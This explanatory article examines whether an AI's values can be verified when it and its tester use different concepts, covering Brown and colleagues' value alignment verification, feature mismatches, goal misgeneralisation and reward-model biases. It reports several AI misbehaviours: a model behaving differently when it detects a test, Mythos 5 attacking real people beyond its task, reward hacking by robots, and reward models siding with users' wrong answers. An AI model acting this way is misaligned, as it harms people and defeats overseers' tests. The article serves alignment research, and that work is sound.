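# Can an AI's values be verified when it and its tester use different concepts?

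## What does it mean for a tester and an AI to have different concepts?

Value alignment is the match between what an artificial intelligence (AI) system pursues and what people want it to pursue. Before a developer or government lets a system act on its own, someone usually tries to check for that match with a value test, which presents situations where the system must choose between, rank or judge options. The tester is the person or group who decides whether the system's values are acceptable.

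Testers write their test scenarios in human terms. A question about whether to break a promise to spare someone an injury only works if the AI and the tester count roughly the same things as promises and injuries. Most current systems are language models, which learn their concepts from huge amounts of text, and this doesn't guarantee that those concepts match the tester's. An AI with different concepts can give exactly the answer the tester hoped for, but for reasons the tester would reject.

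### Values as a reward function

To prove anything about value tests, researchers need a definition of values that they can calculate with. The usual stand-in is a reward function, a rule that gives each situation a number for how good it is. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, used one to design a kind of "driver's test" for robots. They wrote it as

R(s) = w · φ(s)

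where s is a situation, φ(s) is a list of its features and w is a list of weights, one per feature. A feature is a measurable aspect of a situation on which a reward or a choice can depend. To get the reward, multiply each feature by its weight and add up the results.

Suppose a robot fetches coffee, and the features are minutes taken and millilitres spilled. Its owner puts a weight of −1 on each minute and −2 on each millilitre. A careful trip of three minutes with no spill scores −3. A rushed trip of two minutes that spills 5 ml scores −2 − 10 = −12, so the owner wants the careful trip. A second owner puts the same weight on minutes but only −0.1 on each millilitre. This owner scores the same trips at −3 and −2.5, and wants the rushed one. The two owners have the same features but different weights, so they would both understand what they disagreed about.

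If a robot's features φ include neither spills nor anything correlated with them, no change to its weights w will make it careful about spills, because the weights only set how much each feature in φ matters.

Brown and colleagues point out that the features in the formula can be arbitrarily complicated functions of the situation. "A person was hurt" could be one of them. This makes the formula very general, but it also means that most of the difficulty lies in φ, because someone or something has to decide which situations count as a person being hurt before the features can be weighed. Their central proof assumes that the human and the robot use the same features.

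*Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption and gives each side its own φ. A person judges a scene using φ_H, built from what they see and hear. The robot uses φ_R, built from camera images and joint angles. When the person corrects the robot or compares two of its actions, their judgement is based on φ_H, but the robot interprets it as if it were based on φ_R, so it can learn the wrong reward. The paper's example is a cleaning robot whose reward counts only the dust it collects. The best plan under that reward is to dump the dust back on the floor and sweep it up again. The owner had other features in mind, such as covering the whole house and not adding dust.

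Some researchers don't accept that a reward function can represent values. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on value alignment and found that 79% never define or describe values, 82% use preferences as a proxy for them and 90% treat them as measurable. These percentages are approximate, because the researchers classified the papers themselves and agreed only about 75% of the time on whether a paper defines values. They argue that this approach reduces values to binary choices and ignores the social setting that gives them meaning. The criticism is fair, but giving up numerical measures wouldn't solve the problem of different concepts, because a principle such as "do no harm" depends just as much on what counts as harm.

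### Concepts and representations

A concept is a way of grouping situations together, which an agent uses to predict, judge and choose. *Science Education as Conceptual Change* (Carey, 2000) describes concepts as mental units about the size of a single word, such as "alive", "heat" or "weight". A concept can supply a feature in the formula above. The feature is 1 if the situation belongs to the group and 0 if it doesn't.

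Sharing a word is weak evidence of sharing a concept. In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) borrow a thought experiment from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. A linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. The word might mean "rabbit", "undetached rabbit part" or a brief stage in a rabbit's life, and every act of pointing fits all three.

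Concepts can also differ in more ordinary cases, whenever people give AI systems instructions. *Alignment Games* (Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of someone who asks an AI to make a poster more appealing for a five-year-old. The requester is thinking of bold shapes and less text, but the AI produces bright colours and cartoons. The paper's framework separates differences in which attributes each side considers from differences in how important each side thinks they are, which is close to the split between φ and w. The requester can see the cartoons and object, whereas a tester who receives only "option B" has far less information.

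A representation is the internal state, usually a list of numbers, that a system uses to encode an input. ResNet-50, a program that labels photographs, turns each picture into 2,048 numbers just before it picks a label. None of these numbers is marked "cat", so if the network has a concept of cats, researchers have to find it in the pattern of numbers, for instance by checking whether cat pictures get similar lists. Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026) ran this check in *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?* and found that cat pictures do get similar lists, and that these lists are closer to those for dogs than to those for cars.

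### Testing from outside and from inside

A tester can study an AI from outside, through its choices and answers, or from inside, through its activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes an input. Psychologists mostly work from outside. They treat people as black boxes and work backwards from behaviour, as Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues describe in *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023). For example, they might ask volunteers how similar pairs of objects are, then draw a map that places similar objects close together. These methods also work on machines.

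Different outside methods can give very different results. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 language models to list whatever properties came to mind for a set of abstract nouns. They sorted the replies into categories (senses and movement, inner states and emotion, social life, word association) and compared the mix for each word with the mix that people produce. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the best model scored 0.37, while two groups of people would score about 0.97. The models relied heavily on word associations and mentioned emotions and inner states less often than people did.

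The researchers then asked the models to rate nouns directly on 14 dimensions, including emotion and morality. The best model scored 0.76, compared with an estimated 0.89 between people. So the models can apply these dimensions when a question names them, but they don't use them as people do when unprompted. This should worry testers, because a value test normally names the concept it is about, while a system doing an ordinary task gets no such prompt. However, listing associations is very different from making decisions, and a model that describes justice with synonyms could still choose as people do.

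The problem may not go away as models get larger. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) reject the view that larger models will converge on human concepts. They argue that systems that outperform people will have ideas that people lack, and suggest that such an idea lay behind a surprising move by the Go program AlphaGo in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. In the tests by Chlapanis and colleagues, larger models gave ratings closer to people's, but size made no reliable difference to the properties they listed unprompted.

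Researchers who look inside an AI can find distinctions that never show up in its answers, but they tend to find the ones they already have words for. Hewitt and colleagues mention the "sentiment neuron", a single unit in a network whose activity roughly tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Because of the label, people may assume that the unit stands for sentiment as they understand it, but researchers had shown only that the two overlap.

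### Four kinds of mismatch

The AI may lack a human concept altogether. Rane and colleagues use the example of young children who watch an adult pour equal amounts of juice into a short, wide glass and a tall, thin one, and then insist that the tall glass has more. These children have no concept of volume. Such a child can sincerely agree that everyone should get the same amount and then share out the juice by height. Ponde and colleagues studied a similar gap in image networks, using pictures of rangoli, a South Asian floor art that was not among the networks' training labels. The networks' activations were much less consistent across rangoli pictures than across cat pictures, and the networks gave the rangoli many unrelated labels.

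An AI may merge two concepts that the tester keeps separate. Smith, Carey and Wiser found in *On differentiation* (1985) that children don't separate weight from density until they are about eight or nine. Before then, a child has no good way to say that a large cushion weighs more than a steel marble even though steel is denser.

Ponde and colleagues may have found a merger inside GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model. They divided the typical distance between two classes of text by the typical distance within a class, so a ratio of 1.0 means no separation. The ratio was 1.41 for computer science and Shakespeare, but 1.01 for hateful and non-hateful tweets. This is limited evidence of a merger because they used 100 tweets per class and averaged over whole sentences, and a distance taken across 2,880 numbers can miss a distinction that appears in only a few of them.

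An AI may split a concept that the tester treats as one. Many languages have a single word for blue and green. If a speaker of one of them asks an English speaker to put away the toys of that colour, and happens to point only at blue ones, the English speaker may leave the green toys on the floor. A tester runs the same risk whenever all the test cases fall on one side of a distinction that only the AI makes. Scientists have both split and merged human concepts. Smith and colleagues cite Joseph Black, who separated heat from temperature, and Galileo, who merged Aristotle's natural and artificial motion.

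Sometimes the human list is missing a concept. In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) describe one way to notice this. The missing concept can make the known concepts relate to each other in ways that contradict the list. The researchers detected such contradictions in the representations of language and vision models.

Finally, an AI's concept may include part of a human concept along with things outside it. Rane and colleagues cite an image classifier that learned to use "wolf" for the snow in the background of wolf pictures. It correctly labels photographs of wolves in snow, but mislabels a wolf on grass or another animal in snow.

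Real cases won't always fit one of these headings, and two concepts can differ even when they cover the same things. For example, people find a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin, though both are birds. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) reports that language models form broad categories well but match such human judgements only modestly.

### A running example: harm and complaints

A hypothetical AI agent manages repairs for a large landlord. The tester wants it to avoid harm to a person, but its choices depend instead on whether a complaint is on record. The tester gives harm the same negative weight that the agent gives a recorded complaint, so in the notation above they agree on w and differ in φ.

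The tester writes some cases: a gas leak, a broken stair, a flat without heating in January. In each, the tenants who come to harm complain and the others don't. Harm and "complaint recorded" therefore always take the same value, and the agent chooses as the tester would. The tester has not thought of the frail tenant who falls ill and tells nobody, or the healthy one who files a complaint about the colour of the paint. "Complaint recorded" excludes the first tenant and includes the second, so it overlaps only partly with the human concept of harm, as the presence of snow does with the presence of wolves.

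The agent might be able to write an excellent essay on what harm is, but that wouldn't help the silent tenant. In a feature mismatch, the AI's choices depend on features other than those the tester has in mind, whether or not the AI also represents the tester's concept.

### Mismatch and pretence

This can happen without the AI trying to deceive anyone. A deceptive AI understands the question as the tester means it, but to pass the test, it gives an answer that it doesn't act on elsewhere. The child who says that the tall glass holds more juice isn't lying. Similarly, if the landlord's agent has learned to apply the word "harm" to recorded complaints, it is sincere when it says that it avoids harm, but it still misleads the tester.

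Hiding the test or checking for lies might expose an AI that pretends, but neither would expose the landlord's agent, because the agent isn't lying and would make the same choices watched or unwatched. Test recognition is a separate cause of false passes, since a model that suspects a test may behave better than it otherwise would. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), by the forum writer cheema, reports that the AI company Anthropic found signs in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model had treated the situation as a test and let that shape a choice.

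Actual incidents can be hard to classify. In July 2026 an earlier model, Mythos 5, tried to attack real people outside its assigned task during a cybersecurity test by the British government's AI Security Institute. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues re-created the situation in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. So it could apply the concept of a real person when asked, but it didn't act accordingly. It may stop applying the concept once it is busy with a task, or it may be using the simulation as a convenient excuse, and its behaviour alone doesn't show which.

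## How can values be tested when concepts are shared?

The landlord's agent would be much easier to check if it and the tester agreed about which situations count as harm. The tester would then only have to find out how much weight the agent gives harm relative to everything else. Brown and colleagues study this easier problem in *Value Alignment Verification*. They prove that, under strong assumptions, a tester can check a robot's priorities with a short list of questions, and that no robot with the wrong priorities can pass.

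### What a pass means

Brown and colleagues define alignment by results. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every situation. Its value in a situation s is the total reward that a robot can expect if it follows the policy from there, with later rewards counting for slightly less. A robot is ε-aligned (epsilon-aligned) if

V_best(s) − V_robot(s) ≤ ε for every situation s

where V_best is the value of the best possible policy and V_robot is the value of the robot's own. Both values use the human's reward function, so ε is a limit on how much the human can lose by letting the robot decide. In the coffee example, the careful trip scored −3 and the rushed trip −12. A robot that always rushes therefore costs its first owner 9 points per trip, so for a single trip it meets the definition with ε = 9 but not with ε = 8. Exact alignment means ε = 0.

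This is stricter than requiring a high average score. A robot that does the best possible thing in 999 situations and something terrible in the thousandth isn't aligned, even if the thousandth situation is very rare.

The proof also requires the robot to be rational, meaning that it always picks an action with the highest expected total reward under its own reward function, R′(s) = w′ · φ(s), where the weights w′ are fixed. This assumption makes a short test possible because the weights then determine what the robot will do in situations the tester never asks about.

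### The aligned reward polytope

Robots with different weights can behave identically, so the tester doesn't need to know a robot's exact weights. In the coffee example, the careful trip is (3, 0) and the rushed trip is (2, 5), measured in minutes and millilitres. Subtracting the rushed trip from the careful one gives (1, −5). The robot prefers the careful trip if the sum of these differences, each multiplied by the robot's weight for it, is positive.

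The first owner's weights, (−1, −2), give −1 + 10 = 9. A robot with weights (−2, −3) gets −2 + 15 = 13, so it makes the same choice despite the different weights. A robot with the second owner's weights, (−1, −0.1), gets −1 + 0.5 = −0.5 and rushes. Any robot that penalizes delay will pass as long as it penalizes a spilled millilitre more than a fifth of a minute of delay.

For a longer task, the tester compares an action a that is optimal for the human with an action b that isn't, in every situation s. The tester adds up the features the robot can expect to encounter if it takes a and then follows the human's best policy, again counting later features slightly less. This total is Φ(s, a), and the tester calculates Φ(s, b) the same way. The difference Φ(s, a) − Φ(s, b) is one row of a matrix called Δ. The robot passes if every entry of Δw′ is positive.

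When every entry of Δw′ is positive, the human's best policy is also the robot's best policy, at least in the simple case where the human has one best action in each situation. This follows from a standard result about planning, that if no single change of action improves a policy, no combination of changes does either. So a robot that satisfies all these conditions can't prefer a plan containing many wrong actions.

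Each row of Δ allows only the weights on one side of a flat boundary. The weights that satisfy every row form the aligned reward polytope. If a robot's weights are in this region, doubling them all keeps them there, because only the ratios between weights affect its choices. A robot whose weights are all zero is outside the region, because its result for every row is 0 and the test requires more than 0.

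Even a small simulated world can produce thousands of rows, but most of them are redundant. If one row already requires a millilitre to matter more than a fifth of a minute, a row that requires it to matter more than a tenth of a minute adds nothing. The tester can find and delete such rows with linear programming, a standard method for problems made up of linear inequalities. The test then only has to cover the remaining rows.

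### Four kinds of question

Brown and colleagues' first theorem covers four kinds of access to the robot, any one of which is enough for exact verification.

The easiest for the tester is to ask for the weights. This takes one question, after which the tester multiplies Δ by the answer.

If the robot can't report its weights, the tester can ask how much reward it assigns to particular situations. Each answer gives one equation in the weights, so with k features the tester needs at most k well-chosen situations. Suppose a coffee robot assigns −6 to the trip with features (3, 0) and −19 to the trip with features (2, 5). The first answer gives a weight of −2 on minutes, and the second then gives a weight of −3 on millilitres.

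The tester can also ask about values, meaning how much total reward the robot expects from a situation onwards, or from taking a particular action there. Subtracting the expected value of the next situation leaves the reward for the current one, and the tester can then solve for the weights as before. This only works if the tester knows how likely each action is to lead to each next situation.

Finally, the tester can show the robot two trajectories, which are complete sequences of situations and actions, and ask which it prefers. One answer shows only which side of one boundary the weights are on, but the tester can choose the pairs so that a robot that answers them all correctly must have weights inside the polytope.

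These preference questions are the closest of the four to the value tests people give language models. A language model has no labelled list of weights for testers to read, and if it outputs a number for how good a situation is, that may not be the number that guides its choices.

### Two questions about an island

Brown and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a gridworld, a simulated world made of squares. A robot on an island has to reach a goal without walking into the water. The human gives +50 for the goal, −1 for each land square and −50 for each water square. Two preference questions are enough to verify a robot here. One checks whether it would rather go to the goal than visit more land squares, and the other whether it would rather walk on land than in water.

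This simplified version uses made-up routes and doesn't discount later rewards. The features are, in order, goal, land and water, so the human's weights are (50, −1, −50).

For the first question, the tester compares the features of a direct route, (1, 2, 0), with those of a wandering one, (1, 4, 0). The difference is (0, −2, 0), and the human's weights give +2. For the second, the tester compares a dry route, (1, 4, 0), with a wet shortcut, (1, 1, 1). The difference is (0, 3, −1), and the human's weights give −3 + 50 = 47.

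A robot with weights (10, −2, −20) scores 4 and 14, so it passes. A robot with weights (50, −1, −2) scores 2 and −1, so it fails. Its weights penalize water more than land, as the human's do, but not enough to make it walk three extra squares to avoid water. A tester who asked only whether land was better than water would have missed this.

### Why it isn't enough to ask what the robot would do

A more natural test is to put the robot in a situation and watch what it does. These action questions require neither access to its reward function nor trajectories to compare, but in general they can't verify its values exactly.

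One reason is that an action shows only that the robot ranks it at least as high as the alternatives. The robot with zero weights on everything is indifferent between all actions, so it could happen to choose the dry route in every test and then walk into the water next time. A robot must strictly prefer the right action to satisfy the polytope's conditions, and a single choice can't show that.

The other reason is that a robot chooses an action in light of what it plans to do afterwards. If it steps left, stepping left must be best given its own later moves. But the tester calculated each row of Δ assuming that the robot would follow the human's best policy after that step. The tester doesn't know the robot's later moves, so can't translate the step into a condition on the weights. A pair of complete trajectories avoids this problem because the tester has specified everything that happens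 in them.

A tester could avoid some of this by asking about every situation, but then the test is as long as the robot's whole policy. Brown and colleagues also tried shorter action tests, such as asking only about situations where a wrong move would be very bad for the human. These shorter tests are rules of thumb without the theorem's guarantee.

Later work from Brown's group supports the distinction. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, studied the reverse problem, where a human chooses examples to teach a robot the right weights. The geometry is nearly the same, since each example rules out some of the possible weights. They tested demonstrations, which show the robot the right actions, against comparisons between two trajectories. With five examples of each type, demonstrations ruled out more weights, because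 one demonstration implies that the action shown is at least as good as every alternative. With unlimited examples, comparisons ruled out more, because they can also rank two trajectories that are both far from the best.

### How well the tests worked

In Brown and colleagues' gridworld experiments, the tests based on weights and on preferences were perfectly accurate, as the theorem predicts when robots meet all its assumptions, which the simulated ones did. Panigrahi and Patnaik (2022) rebuilt the method from scratch in *[Re] Value Alignment Verification* and also got high accuracy, with few misaligned robots passing and few aligned ones failing. They extended the experiments to robots with more available actions and to rewards that aren't a simple weighted sum of the features.

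All of this requires a human who can write down a reward function, but most people can't say how many points to deduct for a near miss on the motorway. So Brown and colleagues also built tests for simulated driving from preferences alone. The human compares pairs of trajectories, and each answer directly supplies a row of Δ. The tester then deletes the redundant rows and gives the remaining comparisons to the robot.

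When a program answering according to a hidden reward function stood in for the human, one test built from 100 preferences needed only six questions and made no mistakes. In a pilot with labels from a real human, accuracy was 72%.

The drop is not surprising. The method treats every human answer as certain, but people make mistakes, especially when two options are close. Larian and colleagues use a common model of this, in which the chance that someone picks the better trajectory A over B is

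e^(βA) / (e^(βA) + e^(βB))

where A and B stand for the total rewards of the two trajectories and β measures how reliable the person is. If β is 1 and A is better by 2 points, the person gets it right about 88% of the time. That sounds good, but the chance of getting ten such questions right in a row is only about 28%, and a single wrong answer can put a boundary of the polytope in the wrong place. People may also judge driving by things that aren't on the feature list at all. The 72% figure doesn't separate these explanations, and a pilot is too little evidence to say how well the method would work for people in general.

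### Two questions for infinitely many environments

A robot that passes on one island could still fail on another. If no route on the first island goes near the water, none of the robot's choices there depend on how much it dislikes water. Larian and colleagues show more generally that even unlimited feedback in a single environment can leave several reward functions that fit equally well but lead to different behaviour elsewhere. They therefore pick the environments first, each time choosing the one that rules out the most remaining weights, and then pick examples within them that take little effort to give. For the same budget, robots taught this way did better in new environments than robots whose examples were spread evenly.

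In their second theorem, Brown and colleagues prove that a test with two queries can verify a robot across an infinite set of environments.

Two queries could be enough if they use lotteries. If the human's rewards are rescaled so that the best situation is worth 1 and the worst is worth 0, the human would be indifferent between staying forever in a situation worth 0.7 and taking a gamble with a 70% chance of the best situation forever and a 30% chance of the worst. In the first test environment, the robot can stay or gamble in every situation, and the odds are slightly better than the human would need, so an aligned robot always gambles. In the second, the odds are slightly worse, so an aligned robot always stays. A robot that chooses correctly everywhere in both must assign almost the same rewards as the human, apart from scale, so it can lose only a limited amount of reward in any environment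 made up of the same situations, however they are connected.

The theorem's requirements are hard to meet. The robot must be a rational agent, and every environment must have the same set of situations, which the human and the robot must both recognise. The tester must be able to build any environment at will. A "query" here means access to the robot's whole policy in an environment, so with 10,000 situations the two queries involve 20,000 choices. A tester can't build a real house where a robot chooses between staying put and a 30% chance of a fire, so such a test has to happen in simulation, where the robot may be able to tell that it isn't in a real house.

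### Testing systems that aren't rational agents

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves that a finite test of behaviour can't identify a system's values if the system's behaviour can depend on signs that it is being tested. At best, the test places the system in a group whose members all behave identically during the test, though some may behave differently elsewhere. In Brown and colleagues' terms, the system might act on one set of weights during the test and another afterwards, so a positive Δw′ would be evidence only about the first set.

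Santos-Grueiro trained such a system from Llama-3.2-3B, a small open language model, to show that one can exist. It complied perfectly when the prompt openly signalled an evaluation and behaved differently when an equivalent prompt lacked the signal. Because he trained it to do this, the experiment doesn't measure how often it happens by accident. But ordinary training on examples was enough to produce the behaviour, and the proof applies equally to a system that behaves differently for a purpose and one that is merely fragile.

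Testers who can't assume a rational agent can use statistics instead. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, cite Brown and colleagues' work but don't assume a single true reward function. They describe what people want as a large collection of requirements. Each requirement has a failure score from 0 to 1, a set of situations in which it applies and a highest acceptable average score. For a self-driving car, one requirement might limit collisions on roads with sudden hazards, and another might limit how far the car strays from normal human driving on quiet roads. A car that fails the first requirement can't make up for it by driving well on quiet roads.

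The tester draws requirements at random, tries the system in several situations for each, and accepts it only if it passes them all. Suppose the tester wants to catch any system that misses more than 5% of the requirements by more than 0.1, and will accept a 5% risk of letting such a system through. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's formula gives 120 requirements with 35 situations each, or 4,200 trials. Brown and colleagues' driving test needed only six questions because they made strong assumptions about how the robot chooses.

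The statistical test works whatever features the system uses, since the tester only counts failures. But its guarantee covers only the collection of requirements the tester draws from. If nobody includes a requirement about tenants who fall ill without complaining, the landlord's agent can pass without cheating. The guarantee also applies only to a system that was final before the test. A developer who uses the results to improve the system needs a new sample of requirements for the next test.

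Brown is still interested in short tests. *High-Confidence Guarantees for Safe Reward and Policy Learning Under Uncertainty* (Brown, 2025), a set of slides for a talk, lists "unit tests" for rewards and policies as a research goal. Programmers use the term for small automatic checks on the parts of a program.

### Where the proof depends on shared features

Brown and colleagues call shared features their biggest assumption. Larian and colleagues make the same assumption, since their robots also learn weights for a list of features known in advance.

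The proof of the first theorem uses the assumption when the tester multiplies Δ by w′. The tester calculates Δ from the human's features, so in the coffee example its first column is about minutes and its second about millilitres. For the product to mean anything, the first number in w′ must be the robot's weight on minutes and the second its weight on millilitres.

In the notation that Bobu and colleagues use, with φ_H for the human's features and φ_R for the robot's, the robot actually prefers action a to action b when

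w′ · (Φ_R(s, a) − Φ_R(s, b)) > 0

but the tester checks whether

w′ · (Φ_H(s, a) − Φ_H(s, b)) > 0

The proof treats these as the same inequality, which is justified if φ_R = φ_H.

All four kinds of question rely on this step. If the tester asks for weights, the robot's list might have the wrong length. If the tester asks for rewards, the problem is harder to notice, because with two features and two well-chosen situations, the equations always have a solution. The tester will therefore get a weight for minutes and a weight for millilitres even from a robot whose rewards depend on neither. Questions about values have the same weakness, because the tester first converts the answers into rewards.

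Preference questions look safer because a correct answer establishes that the robot prefers, say, the dry route to the wet shortcut, whatever features it uses. To predict its preferences among other routes, the tester treats each answer as a limit on the robot's weights for land and water. If the robot's choices depend on something else, its correct answers establish only its preferences among the tested routes.

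## How can an AI pass a preference test and still value something else?

Suppose the landlord's agent is deciding which repairs to carry out. Let t be 1 if it finishes a job and 0 if it doesn't, let h be 1 if a tenant comes to harm, and let c be 1 if a complaint is on record. The tester's reward is 2t − 3h and the agent's is 2t − 3c. They score six possible outcomes like this:

| Outcome | t | h | c | Tester's score | Agent's score |
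|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job done, no harm, no complaint | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Nothing done, no harm, no complaint | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Job done, harm, complaint | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Nothing done, harm, complaint | 0 | 1 | 1 | −3 | −3 |
| Job done, harm, no complaint | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| Job done, no harm, complaint | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | −1 |

The tester builds a test from the top four rows, where tenants complain exactly when they are harmed. The agent ranks all six pairs of these four outcomes as the tester does, so it passes.

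The tester and the agent disagree about unreported harm. Suppose replacing a boiler in January would leave a frail tenant without heating for a week, and the tenant never complains. The tester scores the job at −1, against 0 for doing nothing, so it would leave the boiler alone. The agent scores the job at 2 and goes ahead. It also gives a 2 to a job that hurts nobody, so it would have no reason to choose a safe way of replacing the boiler over a harmful one. In the bottom row, the agent is too cautious, because it would rather leave a flat unpainted than paint it and get a complaint about the colour.

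### What the answers rule out

To see how much the test establishes, give the agent unknown weights w_t, w_h and w_c. It prefers outcome A to outcome B if

w_t Δt + w_h Δh + w_c Δc > 0

where Δ means A's value minus B's. In every pair from the top four rows, Δh equals Δc, so the left side becomes w_t Δt + (w_h + w_c) Δh. The agent's answers depend on the sum of its weights on harm and complaints, and never on how it divides that sum between them.

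Any agent passes the test if w_t is positive and w_h + w_c is less than −w_t. The tester's weights (2, −3, 0), the agent's weights (2, 0, −3) and the weights (2, 3, −6) all meet these conditions. An agent with the last set likes harm but dislikes complaints even more, and would score the frail tenant's week without heating at 5.

Asking a thousand more questions would not rule out any of the three agents if harmed tenants complain in every one. A preference test constrains an AI only along the feature differences that the test contains. The same is true of Brown and colleagues' short test, which covers every difference that matters among the features on the tester's list and none outside it.

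The tester could catch the landlord's agent by also asking it to choose between unreported harm and doing nothing. Passing requires w_t + w_h to be negative, and the agent's total is 2, so it would fail. But the tester could write that question on purpose only if they thought of complaints as separate from harm, because a tester can't deliberately vary a feature they have no concept of.

A tester might by chance include a harmed tenant who doesn't complain. If one harmed tenant in 20 stays silent and the tester draws 50 cases of harm at random from real life, there is a 92% chance that at least one involves a silent tenant. This helps only if the tester labels that case correctly. A tester who learns of harm from the complaints file will record the silent tenant as unharmed and mark the agent's wrong answer as correct.

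*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that an AI trained on feedback from an evaluator who can make mistakes may learn to predict the evaluator's verdict rather than to be honest, even if every verdict during training was correct. The two goals produce the same behaviour until the evaluator gets something wrong.

### Learned rewards that pass and fail

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He et al., 2022) demonstrates this failure in simulated robots. Two of the researchers, Daniel Brown and Anca Dragan, had also worked on the verification proof.

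The researchers used three main tasks: moving an arm to a target, feeding a patient with a spoon and scratching an itch on someone's arm. Each task had a known true reward. They made a competent robot act at random some of the time and recorded the results, which ranged from very good to very poor. They then used the true reward to label the better recording in each pair, and trained a small neural network on 52,326 such comparisons to assign rewards of its own.

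The researchers tested the network on comparisons it hadn't seen, which amounts to a preference test. They then trained a new robot to get as much of the network's reward as possible, and compared it with a robot trained on the true reward.

| Task | Network's accuracy on new comparisons | Success of robot trained on network's reward | Success of robot trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
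| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The network gave higher scores to the robots that failed than to the ones that had learned from the true reward, so poor training of the robots doesn't explain the failures. On the reaching task, the average score was 45.0 for the robots that failed and 3.4 for the others.

The reaching robot folded up its arm and spun. The network's inputs included several distractor features, which have no effect on the true reward, and one of these was how fast the joints turned. Joints moved slightly faster in good recordings, so the network learned to give a small bonus for speed. This hardly mattered in the recordings, but a robot free to spin at any speed could increase the bonus without limit. When the researchers removed the distractors, performance improved dramatically.

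That remedy didn't work for feeding, where the misleading feature was one that matters to the task. The network received the distance from spoon to mouth as a signed number, which changes sign when the spoon passes the mouth. In nearly all the recordings, the spoon approached the patient from the front, so moving further in that direction had been good. The robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head.

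As the researchers increased the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326, success at feeding rose from 5.7% to 60.3%, but success at scratching rose only from 0 to 1.3%. Accuracy on unseen comparisons predicted behaviour poorly. Some networks that scored 99.5% led to worse behaviour than others that scored 98.5%.

Two further experiments come closer to the case of a missing concept. In one, the researchers hid all information about the food from the network. Success at feeding fell from 97% to 4%, because the robot brought the spoon to the patient's mouth but spilled the food on the way. A robot that couldn't see the food but learned from the true reward succeeded 99% of the time, so the problem was the network's reward rather than the robot's ability to feed someone.

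In the other, the researchers looked at why scratching was so hard. A scratch requires contact with the itch, movement since the last contact and not too much force. The network had all of this information but didn't learn to combine it. Performance rose sharply once the researchers added a single yes-or-no feature, "scratched". So a system can have all the information a concept depends on without having learned the concept.

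These networks were small, and they didn't fail on every task. In one task, a simulated animal has to run, and the true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed. With enough data, the network learned roughly the right reward.

### Agents with the right reward and the wrong goal

An agent can be trained with a correct reward and still learn an unintended goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player dodges obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the end. They call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but uses them to pursue a different goal.

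When *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment, the trained agent got the moved coin in 59% of levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.5%. Coins are often in the path of a player running right, and the small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at staying alive. A careless tester who looked only at the 59% could conclude that the agent was at least fairly keen on coins.

In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze. When they then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. It's hard even to say that the agent was wrong, because its training fitted "find yellow things" and "find lines" equally well. The researchers could only discover which it had learned by separating color from shape.

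### Reward models for language models

Language model developers use learned rewards much like those in Tien and colleagues' experiments. A reward model takes a question and an answer and outputs a score. Developers train it on comparisons between pairs of answers, then train a language model to write answers that it scores highly. RewardBench2, a standard test for reward models, checks whether they score preferred answers above rejected ones.

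In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the one that led the RewardBench2 rankings. They took factual questions on which a model scored the right answer highest, then added a line in which the user suggested a wrong answer. The models switched to favoring the user's wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time, and the leading model did so 31% of the time. In ordinary conversations a user's suggestion is often correct, so "right" and "what the user thinks" can be correlated in the data, much as harm and complaints are.

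Attempts to remove a bias from reward models sometimes created the opposite bias. Older reward models are known for favouring long answers, and developers of newer ones chose their training data to prevent this. Fein and colleagues gave the models correct answers to school maths problems, each in a short version of about 170 words and a padded version of about 480. The oldest model favoured the padded versions, but several newer ones had learned to penalize length so heavily that they preferred concise wrong answers to long correct ones.

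They also found that all five reward models' scores were weakly correlated with how typical an answer was of particular language models' writing, compared with other models'. On average, this accounted for only about 1% of the variation in how the reward models ranked answers, but for some language models it accounted for 4% to 16%. Few testers would think of this property. People have no everyday word for it, and someone reading the answers probably wouldn't notice it.

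The tests have the same problem as the training data. *UNMASK* (2026) searched RewardBench2 for surface features that predict the preferred answer. On safety questions, an apologetic refusal was a perfect predictor. On factual questions, headings were a strong predictor, and in maths a teacherly opening predicted the preferred answer better than correctness did. The search didn't run any reward models, so it shows that these shortcuts exist but not that models use them. But a separate test, RM-Bench, includes hard questions that control for style, and *SteerRM* (2026) notes that many reward models do little better than chance on them.

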